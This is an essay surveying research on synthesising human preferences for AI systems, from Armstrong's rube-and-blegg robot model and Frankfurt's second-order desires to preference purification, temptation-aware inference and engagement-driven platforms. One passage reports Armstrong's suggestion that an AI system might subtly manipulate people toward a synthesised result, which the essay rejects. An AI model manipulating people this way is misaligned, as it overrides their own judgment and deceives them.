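The robot also has two meta-preferences. One, with a weight of 1, is that its preferences about rubes and bleggs should mirror each other. This moves each bin weight by 1 towards its counterpart, so the rube weights become 19, 11 and 11, and the blegg weights become 18, 10 and 10. Repeating the calculation gives about 9.84 for a rube and 9.22 for a blegg. Five rubes are now worth 49.2 and six bleggs 55.3, so the robot sorts the bleggs instead.

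The other meta-preference, with a weight of 2, is that only preferences about the bins should matter. Armstrong therefore subtracts 2 from the weight of each preference about the belt. None of these weights is above 2, so all the belt preferences disappear. If he had halved the weights instead, they would all have survived.

The designer must also choose how to value situations that the partial preferences don't connect. The robot has no preference between a blegg on the belt and a blegg on the floor, so no chain of comparisons links the two. Armstrong's rule gives each group of connected situations an average value of zero. From left to right, the places on the belt are then worth 2, 1, 0 and −1 for a blegg, and leaving the room is worth −2. If the robot is holding a blegg near the end of its shift and can't reach a bin, it will do better to drop the blegg at the left end of the belt than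 on the floor, even though nothing in its partial preferences favours the belt. Armstrong noticed that these values were odd, and wrote that common sense would make them 0, −1, −2 and −3, with −4 for leaving the room. With those values, the robot would have no reason to use the belt.

Deleting the preferences about the belt removes this oddity, but it also has a drawback. Towards the end of the post, strange objects start to arrive on the belt, including some that are alive, float, or glow. The robot can press a button to stop them. If the meta-preference has left it caring only about the bins, the button is worthless, because the robot can ignore the strange objects and go on sorting. If it still has its original preferences about the belt, it loses 4.44 when a rube leaves the room and 2 when a blegg does, and a strange object might count as partly one and partly the other. For an object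 that is half of each, Armstrong's formula for a cautious robot gives the button a value of up to 3.22.

If the synthesis had kept the belt preferences at a tenth of their strength, the button would still be worth about 0.32, which is enough to press it if pressing it has no downside. This example is a better argument for keeping overruled preferences than anything Armstrong says about elegance, although his model lets them fall to zero. The belt preferences would protect the robot only by accident, because its dislike of losing things off the end of the belt had nothing to do with strange objects. But a person's minor preferences might protect them by accident too, and a designer can't know in advance which ones will.

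### Scale, order and loops

The sums also depend on the common scale. *Toy model piece #2* scales each preference so that its average over all worlds is 0 and its maximum is 1. Suppose Ruth can spend Saturday in ten ways, one of which is a party. One of her partial preferences ranks the party first and the other nine options equal, and another ranks the party last and the others equal. On this scale, the first preference gives the party 1 and every other option −1/9, while the second gives the party −9 and every other option 1. The party totals −8, and each of the others totals about 0.89. If we instead scale each preference from 0 for the worst option to 1 for the best, every option totals 1, and Ruth is indifferent.

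Armstrong considers the first result acceptable, even desirable, because a preference against one world rules out only that world, while a preference for one world rules out all the others. The principle is reasonable, but it didn't come from Ruth. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* objects more fundamentally that utility functions neglect the possibility that some values are incommensurable, in which case no scale would be right. The agenda's answer is that a person's own exchange rates between preferences should ultimately decide. But the people who chose one gamble and put a higher price on the other had at least two exchange rates, depending on which question they were asked.

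The order of the steps can also matter. Suppose both of the robot's meta-preferences had a weight of 1, and consider its preference for the floor over the belt, with weights of 2 for rubes and 0 for bleggs. If symmetry comes first, the weights become 1 and 1, and then the rule about bins reduces both to 0. If the rule about bins comes first, they become 1 and 0, and then symmetry makes them ½ and ½. The agenda avoids this by first combining the meta-preferences at each level into one, then applying the result to the level below. But that requires a way to combine them, and some people also have preferences about how to do so.

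In the toy model, the robot has one such preference, which is to reduce each weight by the amount its answers varied when the question was rephrased. Following this preference fully would make a rube worth 9 and a blegg 8.40. Armstrong balances it against the standard method, which has its own default weight that the designer has to set. The choice of weight makes little difference here, because a rube is worth about 1.07 bleggs either way.

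When the robot is asked can change its answer even more. Armstrong adds a second robot and supposes that the first cares equally about both robots' successes when asked at the start. When asked halfway through, it wants to have achieved at least as much as the other. If U is its own success and U′ is the other's, its utility is now roughly the smaller of 2U and U + U′. When U is 30 and U′ is 50, another point for itself adds 2 to its utility, and one for the other robot adds nothing. Once it is ahead, a point for either robot adds 1. If the robot has no meta-preference about which answer to trust, the designer has to decide.

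Meta-preferences could conflict without end if they applied to themselves. Suppose someone has a meta-preference, with a weight of 2, that simple meta-preferences should lose weight. This meta-preference is itself simple, so it reduces its own weight to 0. Nothing then reduces it, so its weight returns to 2 and the cycle repeats. A weight of 1 would be stable, since 2 − 1 = 1, but a program that started at 2 would never reach it. The agenda prevents such loops by putting meta-preferences in order and letting each one affect only those below it. Preferences that refer to themselves don't fit into any order, so the agenda leaves them out and lists them as an unsolved problem.

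Armstrong worries more about an ordinary reaction. If an AI system told Ruth, "This is what you really prefer," she might well say no, simply because a machine was telling her. Her objection would resemble a preference against whatever any synthesis produced. He suggests involving people in the process to make them more willing to accept the result, and adds that, if the result seems safe, we might want the AI system to manipulate people subtly towards it. A reader asked why the system shouldn't just let people change the result, since they would trust it less if they discovered the manipulation. The reader is surely right, because the agenda restricts itself to one-step hypotheticals to keep the AI system from influencing people's values, and that restriction has little point if the system may later change those values to match its calculation.

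### Can the synthesis capture what matters?

Armstrong wrote that standard machine learning should already be able to carry out step 2, the extension to all possible worlds. One reader couldn't see how. The reader valued positive conscious experiences, but had no way to tell whether an arbitrary physical system contained a mind that was having one. People approach such questions by doing philosophy, so perhaps an AI system would have to learn to do it too. Armstrong answered that the difficulty belonged to step 1, which connects the words in people's thoughts to things in the world. He agreed that machine learning was not up to that task "yet, at all". The synthesis can't start without step 1, so it still depends on solving this problem.

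According to the agenda, even a poor approximation of the ideal synthesis would avoid the worst outcomes. Suppose an AI system considers ending all meaningful human contact because contact is sometimes painful and people like to avoid pain. We can easily see that most people's preferences oppose this, so a very intelligent system would see it too. The same reader pointed out that the synthesis was supposed to be a separate procedure whose output goes into the AI system, so the system's intelligence couldn't fix a flawed synthesis. Armstrong clarified that his argument assumed the ideal synthesis was correct and concerned only how badly an approximation could fail.

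When the reader asked how anyone could be confident in the ideal, he referred to the agenda's safeguards and said more research was needed. One safeguard is to check the finished utility function against principles that are hard to express as partial preferences. This would help with an obvious disaster but not much with a subtle one, because the people checking it would have to understand a function built from millions of answers to questions nobody had actually asked.

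A reader of the toy model thought it relied too much on what people say. People have trouble using a consistent scale when some things matter thousands of times more than others, and they often don't realise it. A system that builds its model from their answers will repeat their errors, so the reader wanted one that could also learn about these errors from other evidence.

### Many models of one person

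Another commenter on the agenda pointed out that the finished utility function belongs to the AI system's model of the person, not to the person. Once we have chosen a model and a method, there are no further "actual preferences" to compare the result with. Armstrong agreed and said this was one reason he wrote about synthesising preferences rather than learning them.

Charlie Steiner, who criticised Worley's claim that preferences come after decisions, builds his alternative on this idea. An observer can model the same person in many ways, and each model implies different preferences. In one model, Ruth enjoys messages. In another, she worries about the babysitter, and in a third, she reaches for anything that buzzes. All three fit her behaviour at dinner, but they imply different answers about whether she would want a phone that screens her messages. In Steiner's approach, an AI system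 keeps many such models, most of them imperfect, and reconciles the preferences they imply.

A reader who studies human motivation thought this was basically the idea that a person consists of subagents, parts with their own goals that bargain with one another. Steiner disagreed. We can describe a thermostat as a device that wants the room at 20 degrees or as a strip of metal that bends when it warms up. These descriptions lead to different predictions about the room if someone holds a match under the strip, but they don't negotiate with each other. Steiner also noted that people who talk about subagents usually imagine a couple of dozen, mostly distinct, while he had in mind about ten thousand models that mostly overlap.

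Steiner's human example is the trolley problem, in which someone can pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several. He wants to save people and also not to kill anyone, but he doesn't bargain between these wishes by pulling the lever one way for a while and then the other. Some people do bargain with themselves, for instance by promising themselves a reward for doing the chores. He would expect some of the models to include that behaviour, and an AI system that had learned those models might help with the rewards.

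This approach has an advantage over Armstrong's because it doesn't require finding labelled judgements inside a brain. A model can be useful even if nothing in Ruth's head corresponds to it. But the models still have to be combined, and Steiner leaves that to meta-preferences that the AI system would have to learn through the same imperfect models. He also doesn't offer a calculation like the one for the rubes. His account is more convincing about what an observer can know, but it is less specific than Armstrong's and so harder to check for mistakes.

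### From synthesis to concept extrapolation

In the Future of Life Institute interview, Armstrong said that human values are contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and that only the last of these is really hard to deal with. He gave the example of a dubious politician who wins an election and starts to behave like a dictator. People think they should resist tyranny and put up with the results of democracy, but this case has features of both, and they may have no partial preference about the mixture. He concluded that we shouldn't go so far into strange futures that our moral categories stop working, because large losses seem more likely there than large gains.

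The toy model contains a small version of this problem. The robot's utility function covers only red cubes and blue eggs, but purple cubes and purple eggs arrive. The robot could ignore the new objects, treat a purple cube as partly a rube, with a smaller reward for putting it in the rube bin, or use the two spare bins for things in between. *Full toy model for preference learning* doesn't choose among these options, because the answer depends on the learning method, the designer's defaults or the robot's meta-preferences. A purple icosahedron, a nearly round solid with 20 flat faces, is even harder to classify. A robot that pays more attention to sharp edges than to overall shape would consider it closer to a rube, but another robot might consider it closer to a blegg.

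Armstrong's later work is mostly about this problem. *The blue-minimising robot and model splintering* considers a robot that shoots a laser at anything blue. The robot may have no goal and only be following its program, but if its designers trained it with rewards for hitting blue objects, it looks like a badly designed attempt at a robot with a goal. Armstrong proposes having the algorithm improve its own reward function as it learns more about the world. He uses "splintering" for what happens to a concept when features that used to go together no longer do, as with colour and shape in a purple cube. He later called repairing such a concept "concept extrapolation", and in 2022 he co-founded a company, Aligned AI, to work on it.

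This project is narrower than the agenda. It tries to extend a single concept to new cases, which Armstrong considered the hardest part, and it could help any AI system that learns a goal from examples, whether or not the goal came from a person's partial preferences. A system that did this well could correctly apply Ruth's concept of "an interruption" even to a phone unlike any she has owned. It would still need a value for w before it could decide whether to interrupt her.

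## Which layer speaks for the person

Ruth's habit favours reading the message, and her wish at bedtime favours leaving it. In Armstrong's synthesis, her meta-preferences can reduce the weight of her enjoyment but not the reverse, which gives the upper layer an authority that needs justification.

### The robot that turns on the radio

Armstrong examined a simple version of this problem using a robot whose program has several levels. The robot has to put block A into storage. The top level issues the command to grip A, a lower level detects that block B is in the way, and a still lower level has to grip B. That level turns on a radio first. The robot then moves B aside, returns to A and stores it.

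Armstrong wrote two versions of the code for the level that grips B. In the first, its only goal is to hold B, and the code lists turning on the radio and closing the gripper as two ways to do this. The robot tries the radio, finds that it isn't holding B, and closes the gripper. It has a false belief about radios, perhaps because vibrations once shook B loose. In the second version, the goal is both to hold B and to have enjoyment, and the code lists the radio as the way to get enjoyment. Playing music is now an effective step towards a goal that no other level has.

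The two versions look the same to an observer, but someone who can read the code can tell them apart, provided that the quantity labelled "enjoyment" really is enjoyment. Even so, the code for this one level doesn't show what the *robot* wants. Armstrong is willing to say that the first version wants A in storage and makes a mistake while pursuing that goal. The second might want A in storage, the radio on, or some mixture.

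He concludes that the true goal is underspecified unless other parts of the system favour one answer. If a module that reviews the rest of the program repeatedly recommends deleting the enjoyment goal, he counts this as a strong meta-preference and treats the music as noise. If the module accepts the music, there is a stronger case for including it in the goal. Without such a module, several answers are equally valid.

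Armstrong's follow-up post, *preferences in subpieces of hierarchical systems*, is about how much an observer can infer from the program's structure. A subroutine's purpose is set by the code that calls it. Even without understanding the labels, an observer can see that the program keeps running plans until the robot holds B, which suggests that holding B is the purpose. But the standard for judging the subroutine may be in a distant part of the program. If a higher level counts the steps the robot takes, the radio is a waste. If having the radio on is a higher-level goal, the same subroutine is doing well, and an engineer who removed the music would make the robot worse at satisfying its preferences.

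The idea for the robot came from a conversation between Armstrong and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, an AI researcher. Some employees pursue their own interests, so a company doesn't behave as if it were maximising value for its shareholders. Hadfield-Menell asked whether an observer could still work out from the company's behaviour and internal structure that this is its goal.

Armstrong finds a company's meta-preferences in departments such as auditing and personnel. Suppose that salespeople give their friends discounts and staff take long lunches. If the auditors stop every such discount they find, we can call the discounts disloyal. If the personnel department defends the lunches even though they cost money, then tolerable working conditions are part of what the company wants.

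The example supports his conclusion, but it also shows how much we rely on information from outside the company's internal structure. We know that auditors speak for the company because company law and the company's own rules give them that role. An observer who saw only the internal structure would see one group of employees obstructing another. The auditors might also be disloyal, in which case someone else would have to audit them.

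Employees also have interests that matter whether or not the company cares about them. Armstrong says he might side with the people inside a system even if the system's goal were perfectly clear, as with a slave state that wants to invade its neighbours. He gives a subagent's goal more weight the more the subagent resembles an independent being that really enjoys things, so Ruth's habit of reaching for her phone would get little weight.

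### Wanting to want

No law determines which part of Ruth speaks for her. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) is the best-known attempt to identify a part of a person that could. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as to read the message. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, another desire. A person's will is the first-order desire that moves them to act. A second-order volition is a desire for a particular first-order desire to be one's will.

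A second-order desire need not be a volition. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who wants to feel a craving for a drug so that he can understand his addicted patients, but who doesn't want the craving to be his will, that is, to make him take the drug.

Frankfurt then compares addicts who all crave the same drug. The unwilling addict also wants not to take it, and she wants to act on that second desire, but she acts on the craving instead. According to a lecture handout from MIT OpenCourseWare, she acts on one of her own desires whether or not she takes the drug. But the desire she acts on isn't the one she wants to act on, so she can say with some justification that the force moving her is not her own. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, may have the same conflicting desires but doesn't care which one she acts on. A willing addict is glad to be addicted and would try to restore the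 craving if it faded.

Ruth is like the unwilling addict if she wants her bedtime wish to govern what she does at dinner. An AI system could then find her second-order volitions and side with them.

In his 1975 paper *Free Agency*, the philosopher Gary Watson objected that a second-order volition is just another desire. When Ruth wishes that she didn't want to look, she adds a desire to the conflict, and the fact that it is second-order doesn't show that it speaks for her. If we appeal to a third-order desire to have that wish, we can ask the same question about the third-order desire. Watson instead appeals to a different kind of attitude, the person's judgment about what is worth doing. Ruth may judge that dinner with her husband deserves her attention without having any view about her desires.

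Frankfurt had partly anticipated this. He wrote that when people identify decisively with a first-order desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, leaving no further question to answer. Watson thought it arbitrary to stop there. In 1987 Frankfurt defended the stopping point by comparing it to arithmetic. Someone checking a sum could go on checking forever, but stopping isn't arbitrary once they are confident that further checks would give the same result. People who are wholehearted about a desire have stopped for a similar reason. In 1992 he added that being wholehearted requires only satisfaction, meaning no urge to change how things stand within oneself. Satisfaction is the absence of a restless attitude, so no higher attitude needs to approve of it.

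This stops the regress, but it doesn't establish authority. A sum has a correct answer whether or not anyone feels confident, but Frankfurt doesn't identify anything similar that Ruth could be right or wrong about when she stops deliberating. People can also stop resisting a habit because they are tired. If Ruth gave up and felt at peace with her phone, her satisfaction wouldn't show that her earlier wish had been a mistake.

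Many people also lack the clear commitment that the theory needs. Greenspan, a philosopher who used to smoke, notes that Frankfurt's examples typically involve impulses that people disown as shameful or degrading, but she remembers little conflict about being a smoker as such. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon suggests a way to avoid ranking desires by their level. He distinguishes when people are responsible for a desire from what makes it truly theirs. The latter might depend on the desire's role in their life or its relation to their other desires. By that standard, Ruth's wish to pay attention at dinner would have a strong claim to be her own if it also guided how she spends weekends and what she apologises for. An assistant could look for such evidence, though someone would still have to decide how large a role a desire must play to count as the person's own.

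### The rational agent inside

Some economists give priority to the top layer in a different way. They accept that people's choices are inconsistent, treat many of the inconsistencies as mistakes, and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this preference purification. For example, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler want policies to make people better off by their own judgment. They describe bad decisions as ones that people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

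*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) argues that this method treats each person as a perfectly rational agent inside a psychological shell that distorts the agent's decisions. Purification is meant to remove the distortion. But psychologists have found no process that would produce the inner agent's consistent preferences.

In one experiment, students who chose between a coffee mug and various amounts of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who already owned the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12. Being given a mug isn't a good reason to value it twice as much, but that doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. It is easier to identify a mistake when several companies supply identical electricity and a customer picks an expensive tariff, because the prices rank the tariffs independently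 of what the customer thinks.

Sunstein and Thaler describe a cafeteria in which customers tend to take whatever food is displayed most prominently. Infante and colleagues add a customer called Joe, who picks cake if the cake is at the front and fruit if the fruit is. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of Joe's feelings but also perfect self-control, unlimited intelligence and all published information. If purification works, SuperReasoner should choose the same food however the counter is arranged.

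SuperReasoner might have no settled preference between the fruit and the cake. He knows exactly how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but those facts may not determine which is better overall. He still feels drawn to whichever is at the front, and he can follow that feeling without breaking any rule of reasoning. If rationality did require a complete ranking, he would have to invent one, and it would not be evidence of what Joe prefers.

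It doesn't help to identify the inner agent with System 2, psychologists' term for slow, reflective thinking. System 1, which is fast and automatic, evolved earlier and can presumably produce reasonably successful actions by itself. Infante and colleagues see no reason to expect System 2 to work independently. Its main role may be to help when System 1 runs into difficulty.

Hausman replied that purification doesn't need an inner agent, because if Joe cares about his health in general and deeply regrets eating cake, we can conclude that health matters more to him. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, answer with a fuller description of Joe. He cares about his health and appearance, but he also values small pleasures and thinks there is a place in life for spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but he would have regretted having to eat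 the fruit if he had reached the cafeteria without enough money for cake. Asking him which of these situations best represents his true self won't help, because his answer may also depend on where he is when asked.

Someone could drop the inner agent and define purified preferences as those Joe would have if all his attitudes were consistent. This definition makes no claim about hidden processes, but it doesn't determine whether Joe would prefer "always cake" or "always fruit", since both are equally consistent.

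This is a serious problem for anyone who relies on Ruth's bedtime wish, because bedtime is also a context, with no babysitter on her mind and no phone buzzing. But the argument is strongest where reflective judgements change with context, and some may not. Ruth might say the same thing at bedtime, over breakfast and with the phone in her hand.

Infante and colleagues discuss a proposal by Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel that uses such agreement. Under it, the planner respects preferences that hold regardless of irrelevant circumstances and accepts the ambiguity that remains. When Ruth's husband asked where she would like her phone, she ranked "babysitter only" first in either mood, so the planner would respect that preference but leave the order of the hall and the table open. Bernheim and Rangel also suggest discarding choices that people made while their ability to process information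 or carry out their plans was impaired, but someone has to decide what counts as impairment.

Infante and colleagues examine a proposal about a doctor who has to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient, using the patient's inconsistent answers to an earlier survey. They don't object to the doctor adjusting the answers to fit a consistent model, which they call regularisation, as long as nobody claims that the patient had the resulting preferences all along. Armstrong's synthesis can be defended in much the same way, since he says that it constructs preferences instead of discovering them.

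### Starting from the bottom

If reflection gives no stable answer, perhaps an AI system should look to something more basic. In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin considers whether AI systems should aim at people's reward functions. He defines a person's reward function as an innate disposition to treat certain stimuli as valuable for the purpose of learning. Food, sex and some social contact have positive values, and injury and illness have negative ones. People have to learn to value ice cream, books and particular friends. The reward function is therefore more fundamental than other values, which depend on it and on the person's circumstances.

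Butlin tests any such target by asking whether a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person living it. A life high in reward would include plenty of food and little physical suffering. If rewarding social contact requires real friendships, it would include those too. Such a life seems most likely to lack knowledge and achievement, but some researchers think that progress in learning is itself rewarding, much as Demski suggested in explaining curiosity. If so, the high-reward life would also involve acquiring knowledge and developing abilities.

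He also gives reasons for pessimism. In standard reinforcement learning, reward comes from outside the agent, but a human brain generates its own reward signals from what it perceives. On one interpretation, the "agent" is therefore something smaller inside the person, and direct brain stimulation could give it a high-reward life. It is also unclear how pleasure relates to reward. If they are the same, a life of pleasant simulated experiences would score very well, though many philosophers think such a life would not be good. Finally, people seem to learn values through several systems. If these use different reward functions, an AI system has no single function to aim at, and the theory may not fit people at all.

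The possibility that a person has several reward functions is the most damaging for this approach, because the conflict between layers would then recur within the bottom layer. Butlin's list raises another difficulty: since people learn to value particular friends, Ruth's reward function presumably has no term for her husband. It would assign the same value to him as to anyone else whose company was equally rewarding, but Ruth is not indifferent between them.

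### Parts as agents

We could ask how the layers should treat one another instead of choosing one. Jan Kulveit, who works on AI alignment at the research group ACS, wants a mathematical theory for this. In *Hierarchical Agency*, a lightly edited conversation with the AI model Claude, he describes systems, such as states and their citizens, in which it is useful to treat both the whole and its parts as agents. He believes individual human minds can be understood this way too.

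The theory Kulveit wants would have to meet three conditions. The whole and the parts must be the same type of mathematical object, so a model in which agents vote and the result is a contract doesn't qualify. The theory must describe real situations, including those where the whole gains power at the expense of its parts. It must also represent both goals and beliefs. Kulveit hasn't found a theory that meets all three. He mentions Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which suit actions better than goals, and active inference, a relative of predictive processing that expresses nearly everything as beliefs. Worley's layers wouldn't qualify either, because his controllers and the person they belong to are different types of thing.

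Kulveit compares the current state of the subject to the study of conflict before game theory, when generals, gamblers and moralists each understood part of it informally. He hopes a formal theory could even define what it means for a whole to be kind to its parts. He says some people run an "internal dictatorship" that suppresses many of their motives, whereas he tries to get his own desires to cooperate and trust the whole.

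One commenter thought that a collection of agents is a very poor model of a single human mind. They said the idea is far more popular with computer scientists than with neuroscientists, and is of little use. They also worried that AI alignment attracts people who expect too much from formal theories, while people who study complex systems usually combine several partial tools.

The evidence on habits supports part of this criticism. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for food it no longer wants isn't pursuing a goal, so no bargain could satisfy its habit. If Ruth's hand also moves out of habit, an assistant can't bargain with the movement. Her concern about the babysitter is different, because any arrangement that kept her reachable would satisfy it. Treating parts of Ruth as agents may therefore be useful for some parts and misleading for others.

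Which layer speaks for the person can also depend on how a model divides the mind, a point Alexey Turchin raised about Armstrong's research agenda. One model might have a conscious and an unconscious part, both built from partial preferences, while another might have three parts, which he called libido, ego and superego (roughly desire, practical judgement and conscience). An AI system could learn values consistently under either model, so consistency can't show which is right. Turchin wanted researchers to treat the psychological model as a separate input, support it with evidence, and find some way to test the resulting theory of values.

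Suppose that the pull of the phone counts 2 towards reading, Ruth's guilt about rudeness counts 3 towards leaving, and her practical concern about the babysitter counts 1 towards reading. In the two-part model, the unconscious part contains the pull and favours reading by 2, while the conscious part contains the guilt and the concern and favours leaving by 2. If each part gets one vote, the result is a tie. In the three-part model, the libido and the ego vote to read and only the superego votes to leave, so reading wins. The two models give the same result if the system adds up the scores, but a system that lets parts vote or bargain must first divide the person into the right parts.

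Armstrong agreed that different models could lead to different outcomes, but asked whether any would be dramatically wrong. His procedure has many free choices, and he was aiming for an acceptable result. Turchin said he was impressed but not convinced. He found his own values fragile and underdefined, and would rather have an AI system follow established human norms and do as he asked. For example, if he wanted tea, it should bring tea without killing his cat.

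### Tuesday's dinner

Ruth has told her AI assistant that she doesn't want to read messages at dinner. During dinner on Tuesday, her phone buzzes and she starts to reach for it. The assistant can show her the message or hold it for an hour. The table extends the views of Frankfurt, Watson and the economists to this case, although they weren't writing about AI assistants.

| Position | What the assistant does |
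|---|---|
| Armstrong's synthesis | Gives her enjoyment less weight because she wishes she didn't have it, then weighs the remainder against her aim |
| Frankfurt | Holds the message if she is wholehearted about her aim, and has no clear instruction if she is divided |
| Watson | Holds it if she judges that her husband's company is worth more than the message |
| Preference purification | Holds it if she would leave it unread with full attention and self-control |
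| Infante and colleagues | Leaves her free to read it, and doesn't assume that either choice is a mistake |
| Reward function as the target | Does whatever brings her more innate reward over time, using her habit and her aim only as clues |
| Kulveit | Looks for an arrangement that serves both sides, such as letting the babysitter through and saving the rest for later |
| Turchin | Follows her instruction, within ordinary social norms |

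Most of these views could lead the assistant to hold an advertisement for an hour, especially if the babysitter can still get through. They differ more if Ruth says, "Let me see it." Infante and colleagues would give her the message. Under Turchin's rule, the assistant now has two instructions, and by the usual convention the later one replaces the earlier. On Frankfurt's view, the answer depends on whether she endorses her wish to see it, which the assistant can't tell from her words alone. To purify her preferences, the assistant would have to decide whether she is changing her mind or losing her self-control.

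The assistant could have asked her in advance which instruction to follow, but then Joe's problem returns, since she might answer differently on a quiet Sunday than at the table. How easily a mistake can be undone may be a better guide. If the assistant wrongly shows her the message, she can put the phone down. If it wrongly refuses, she may have no way to correct it until dinner is over. For an addict who asks for a drug, the same reasoning could favour refusing, because a dose is much harder to reverse.

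## Learning preferences from behaviour with several sources

An assistant that must choose between Ruth's habit and her instructions usually learns about both from one record of her behaviour. Most preference-learning methods assume that a single, noisily rational chooser produced the whole record. If habit produced some of it and reflection the rest, such a method can infer a preference that fits neither.

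### The bowl on the desk

At Ruth's office, an AI system puts a bowl of sweets on her desk every morning. She eats from it on 19 days out of 20. On ten evenings the system asks whether to leave the bowl out the next day, and nine times she asks it to take the bowl away. (The bowl stays, because her deskmate likes it.)

Suppose the system uses the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 and gives a day without sweets a reward of 0. The reward of eating is then the logarithm of the odds that she chooses it. Ruth nearly always eats when the bowl is there, so the system also counts a vote to keep the bowl as a choice to eat. What it infers depends on the evidence it uses:

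| Evidence | Inferred reward of eating | Predicted days of eating | Predicted requests to remove the bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eating only | 2.94 | 95% | 5% |
| Requests only | −2.20 | 10% | 90% |
| Both | 0.69 | 67% | 33% |

The last row pools 20 choices for sweets with 10 against. It describes someone who mildly likes sweets and often fails to choose what she likes. That person would eat sweets on two days out of three and usually want to keep the bowl, whereas Ruth eats them nearly every day and nearly always wants the bowl gone. A single reward can't represent this conflict, so the model combines Ruth's two strong, opposing tendencies into a weak preference for sweets.

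More data makes this worse if most of it is one kind. After 200 days, with 190 days of eating and the same ten answers, the estimate rises to 2.31, and the system predicts that Ruth will ask for the bowl's removal only 9% of the time. A designer could count each answer ten times, which would bring the estimate back to 0.69, but the record doesn't determine the right multiple.

A richer reward function can fit the record perfectly and still mislead the system. Suppose Ruth likes sweets (+2.94) but dislikes having a bowl on her desk (−5.14). Keeping the bowl is then worth −2.20, so this model reproduces both how often she eats and how often she asks. A system using this model would take the bowl away and bring her sweets on a plate. A model in which sweets within reach trigger eating, while her requests express what she wants, fits just as well. Under that model, the system should take the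 bowl away and bring nothing.

The system could ask whether she would like a plate of sweets at three o'clock. A firm no would count against the idea that she only dislikes the bowl. Such questions can rule out many explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the system would still need an assumption about which of her acts express her preferences.

### Temptation and foresight

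Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, build lapses into their models by letting agents have false beliefs and discount the future hyperbolically. Under hyperbolic discounting, a reward d steps away counts for only 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. With k = 1 and steps of a day, the agent prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which counts as only $55. But $110 in 31 days counts as about $3.44 and $100 in 30 days as about $3.23, so the agent plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when the 30th day arrives.

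In the main example, an agent walks across a grid to lunch. The following numbers are invented. A doughnut gives 8 units of pleasure on arrival and costs 7 one step later, while a vegetarian café gives 3 and then 4. The doughnut shop is 3 steps away and the café is 5, so with k = 1 their discounted values at the start are:

doughnut: 8/4 − 7/5 = 0.60

café: 3/6 + 4/7 = 1.07

The agent therefore sets off for the café. Its route passes the doughnut shop, and at the door the café is still 2 steps away:

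doughnut: 8/1 − 7/2 = 4.50

café: 3/3 + 4/4 = 2.00

A naive agent doesn't foresee this change and ends up eating a doughnut. A sophisticated agent foresees it and takes a 7-step route that avoids the shop, because a café 7 steps away is still worth 0.82. If we inferred their preferences using a model without temptation, we would conclude that the naive agent prefers doughnuts and the sophisticated agent likes walking.

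Evans and colleagues' method considers many possible agents that differ in their tastes, beliefs, impatience and noise. It calculates how likely each one would be to take the observed path, and updates its probabilities accordingly. In one test, the agent ate at the doughnut shop twice and reached the café once, by the long route. The method gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the café. A version that did not model impatience inferred a preference for doughnuts and treated the trip to the café as noise.

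Evans and colleagues showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54% thought the agent preferred the café. The margin of error was 7 points, so this doesn't establish that most people would think so. Results were clearer in another experiment, in which 120 participants first saw the agent choose the café on earlier days. They rated giving in to temptation as the best explanation of the doughnut lunch, and avoiding temptation as the best explanation of the detour.

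These experiments suggest that the method's inferences somewhat resemble people's. They can't show that either set of inferences is right about anyone's preferences, because the agent was imaginary. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* adds that a method built on a list of known biases will make wrong inferences if the list is incomplete. Habit is missing from this list. Hyperbolic discounting can explain why someone chooses an immediate pleasure, but it doesn't explain why Ruth's hand moves before she has noticed the sound. The paper suggests assuming that people make sensible use of limited time and attention, which would at least constrain the errors a system can attribute to them.

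### When more engagement means less benefit

Online platforms face the bowl problem with much more data. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to a party host whose guest has eaten nearly all the crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl. In the paper's model, even a platform that only wants to help its users can harm them, because it judges what they want by how long they stay.

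The model divides a user into an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2. The user sees one item after another, such as posts or videos, and four quantities determine what happens:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2 while it is still interested.
- W is what system 2 could have gained by spending that time elsewhere.
- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 is still interested.
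- p is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the user goes on to the next one automatically. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

System 2 stays interested for an average of 1/(1 − q) items and gains v − W from each. After that, system 1 keeps the user there for an average of p/(1 − p) more items, each of which costs W. The expected benefit S and session length T are therefore

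E[S] = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

E[T] = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the first formula gives a negative number, system 2 foresees this and the user doesn't visit at all. With v = 2 and W = 1, we get:

| Content | p | q | Session length | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.8 | 5 | 5 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| As moreish as the user will tolerate | 0.83 | 0.8 | 10 | 0 |
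| More moreish still | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.9 | 10 | 10 |

The third and fifth rows have the same session length, but one user gains nothing from the visit and the other gains 10. A platform that sees only session lengths can't tell these two users apart. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a platform can change only moreishness, the content with the longest sessions always leaves the user with a benefit of zero. Sessions get longer as the content becomes more moreish, until the visit is barely worth making. If the content is slightly more moreish than that, the user quits altogether.

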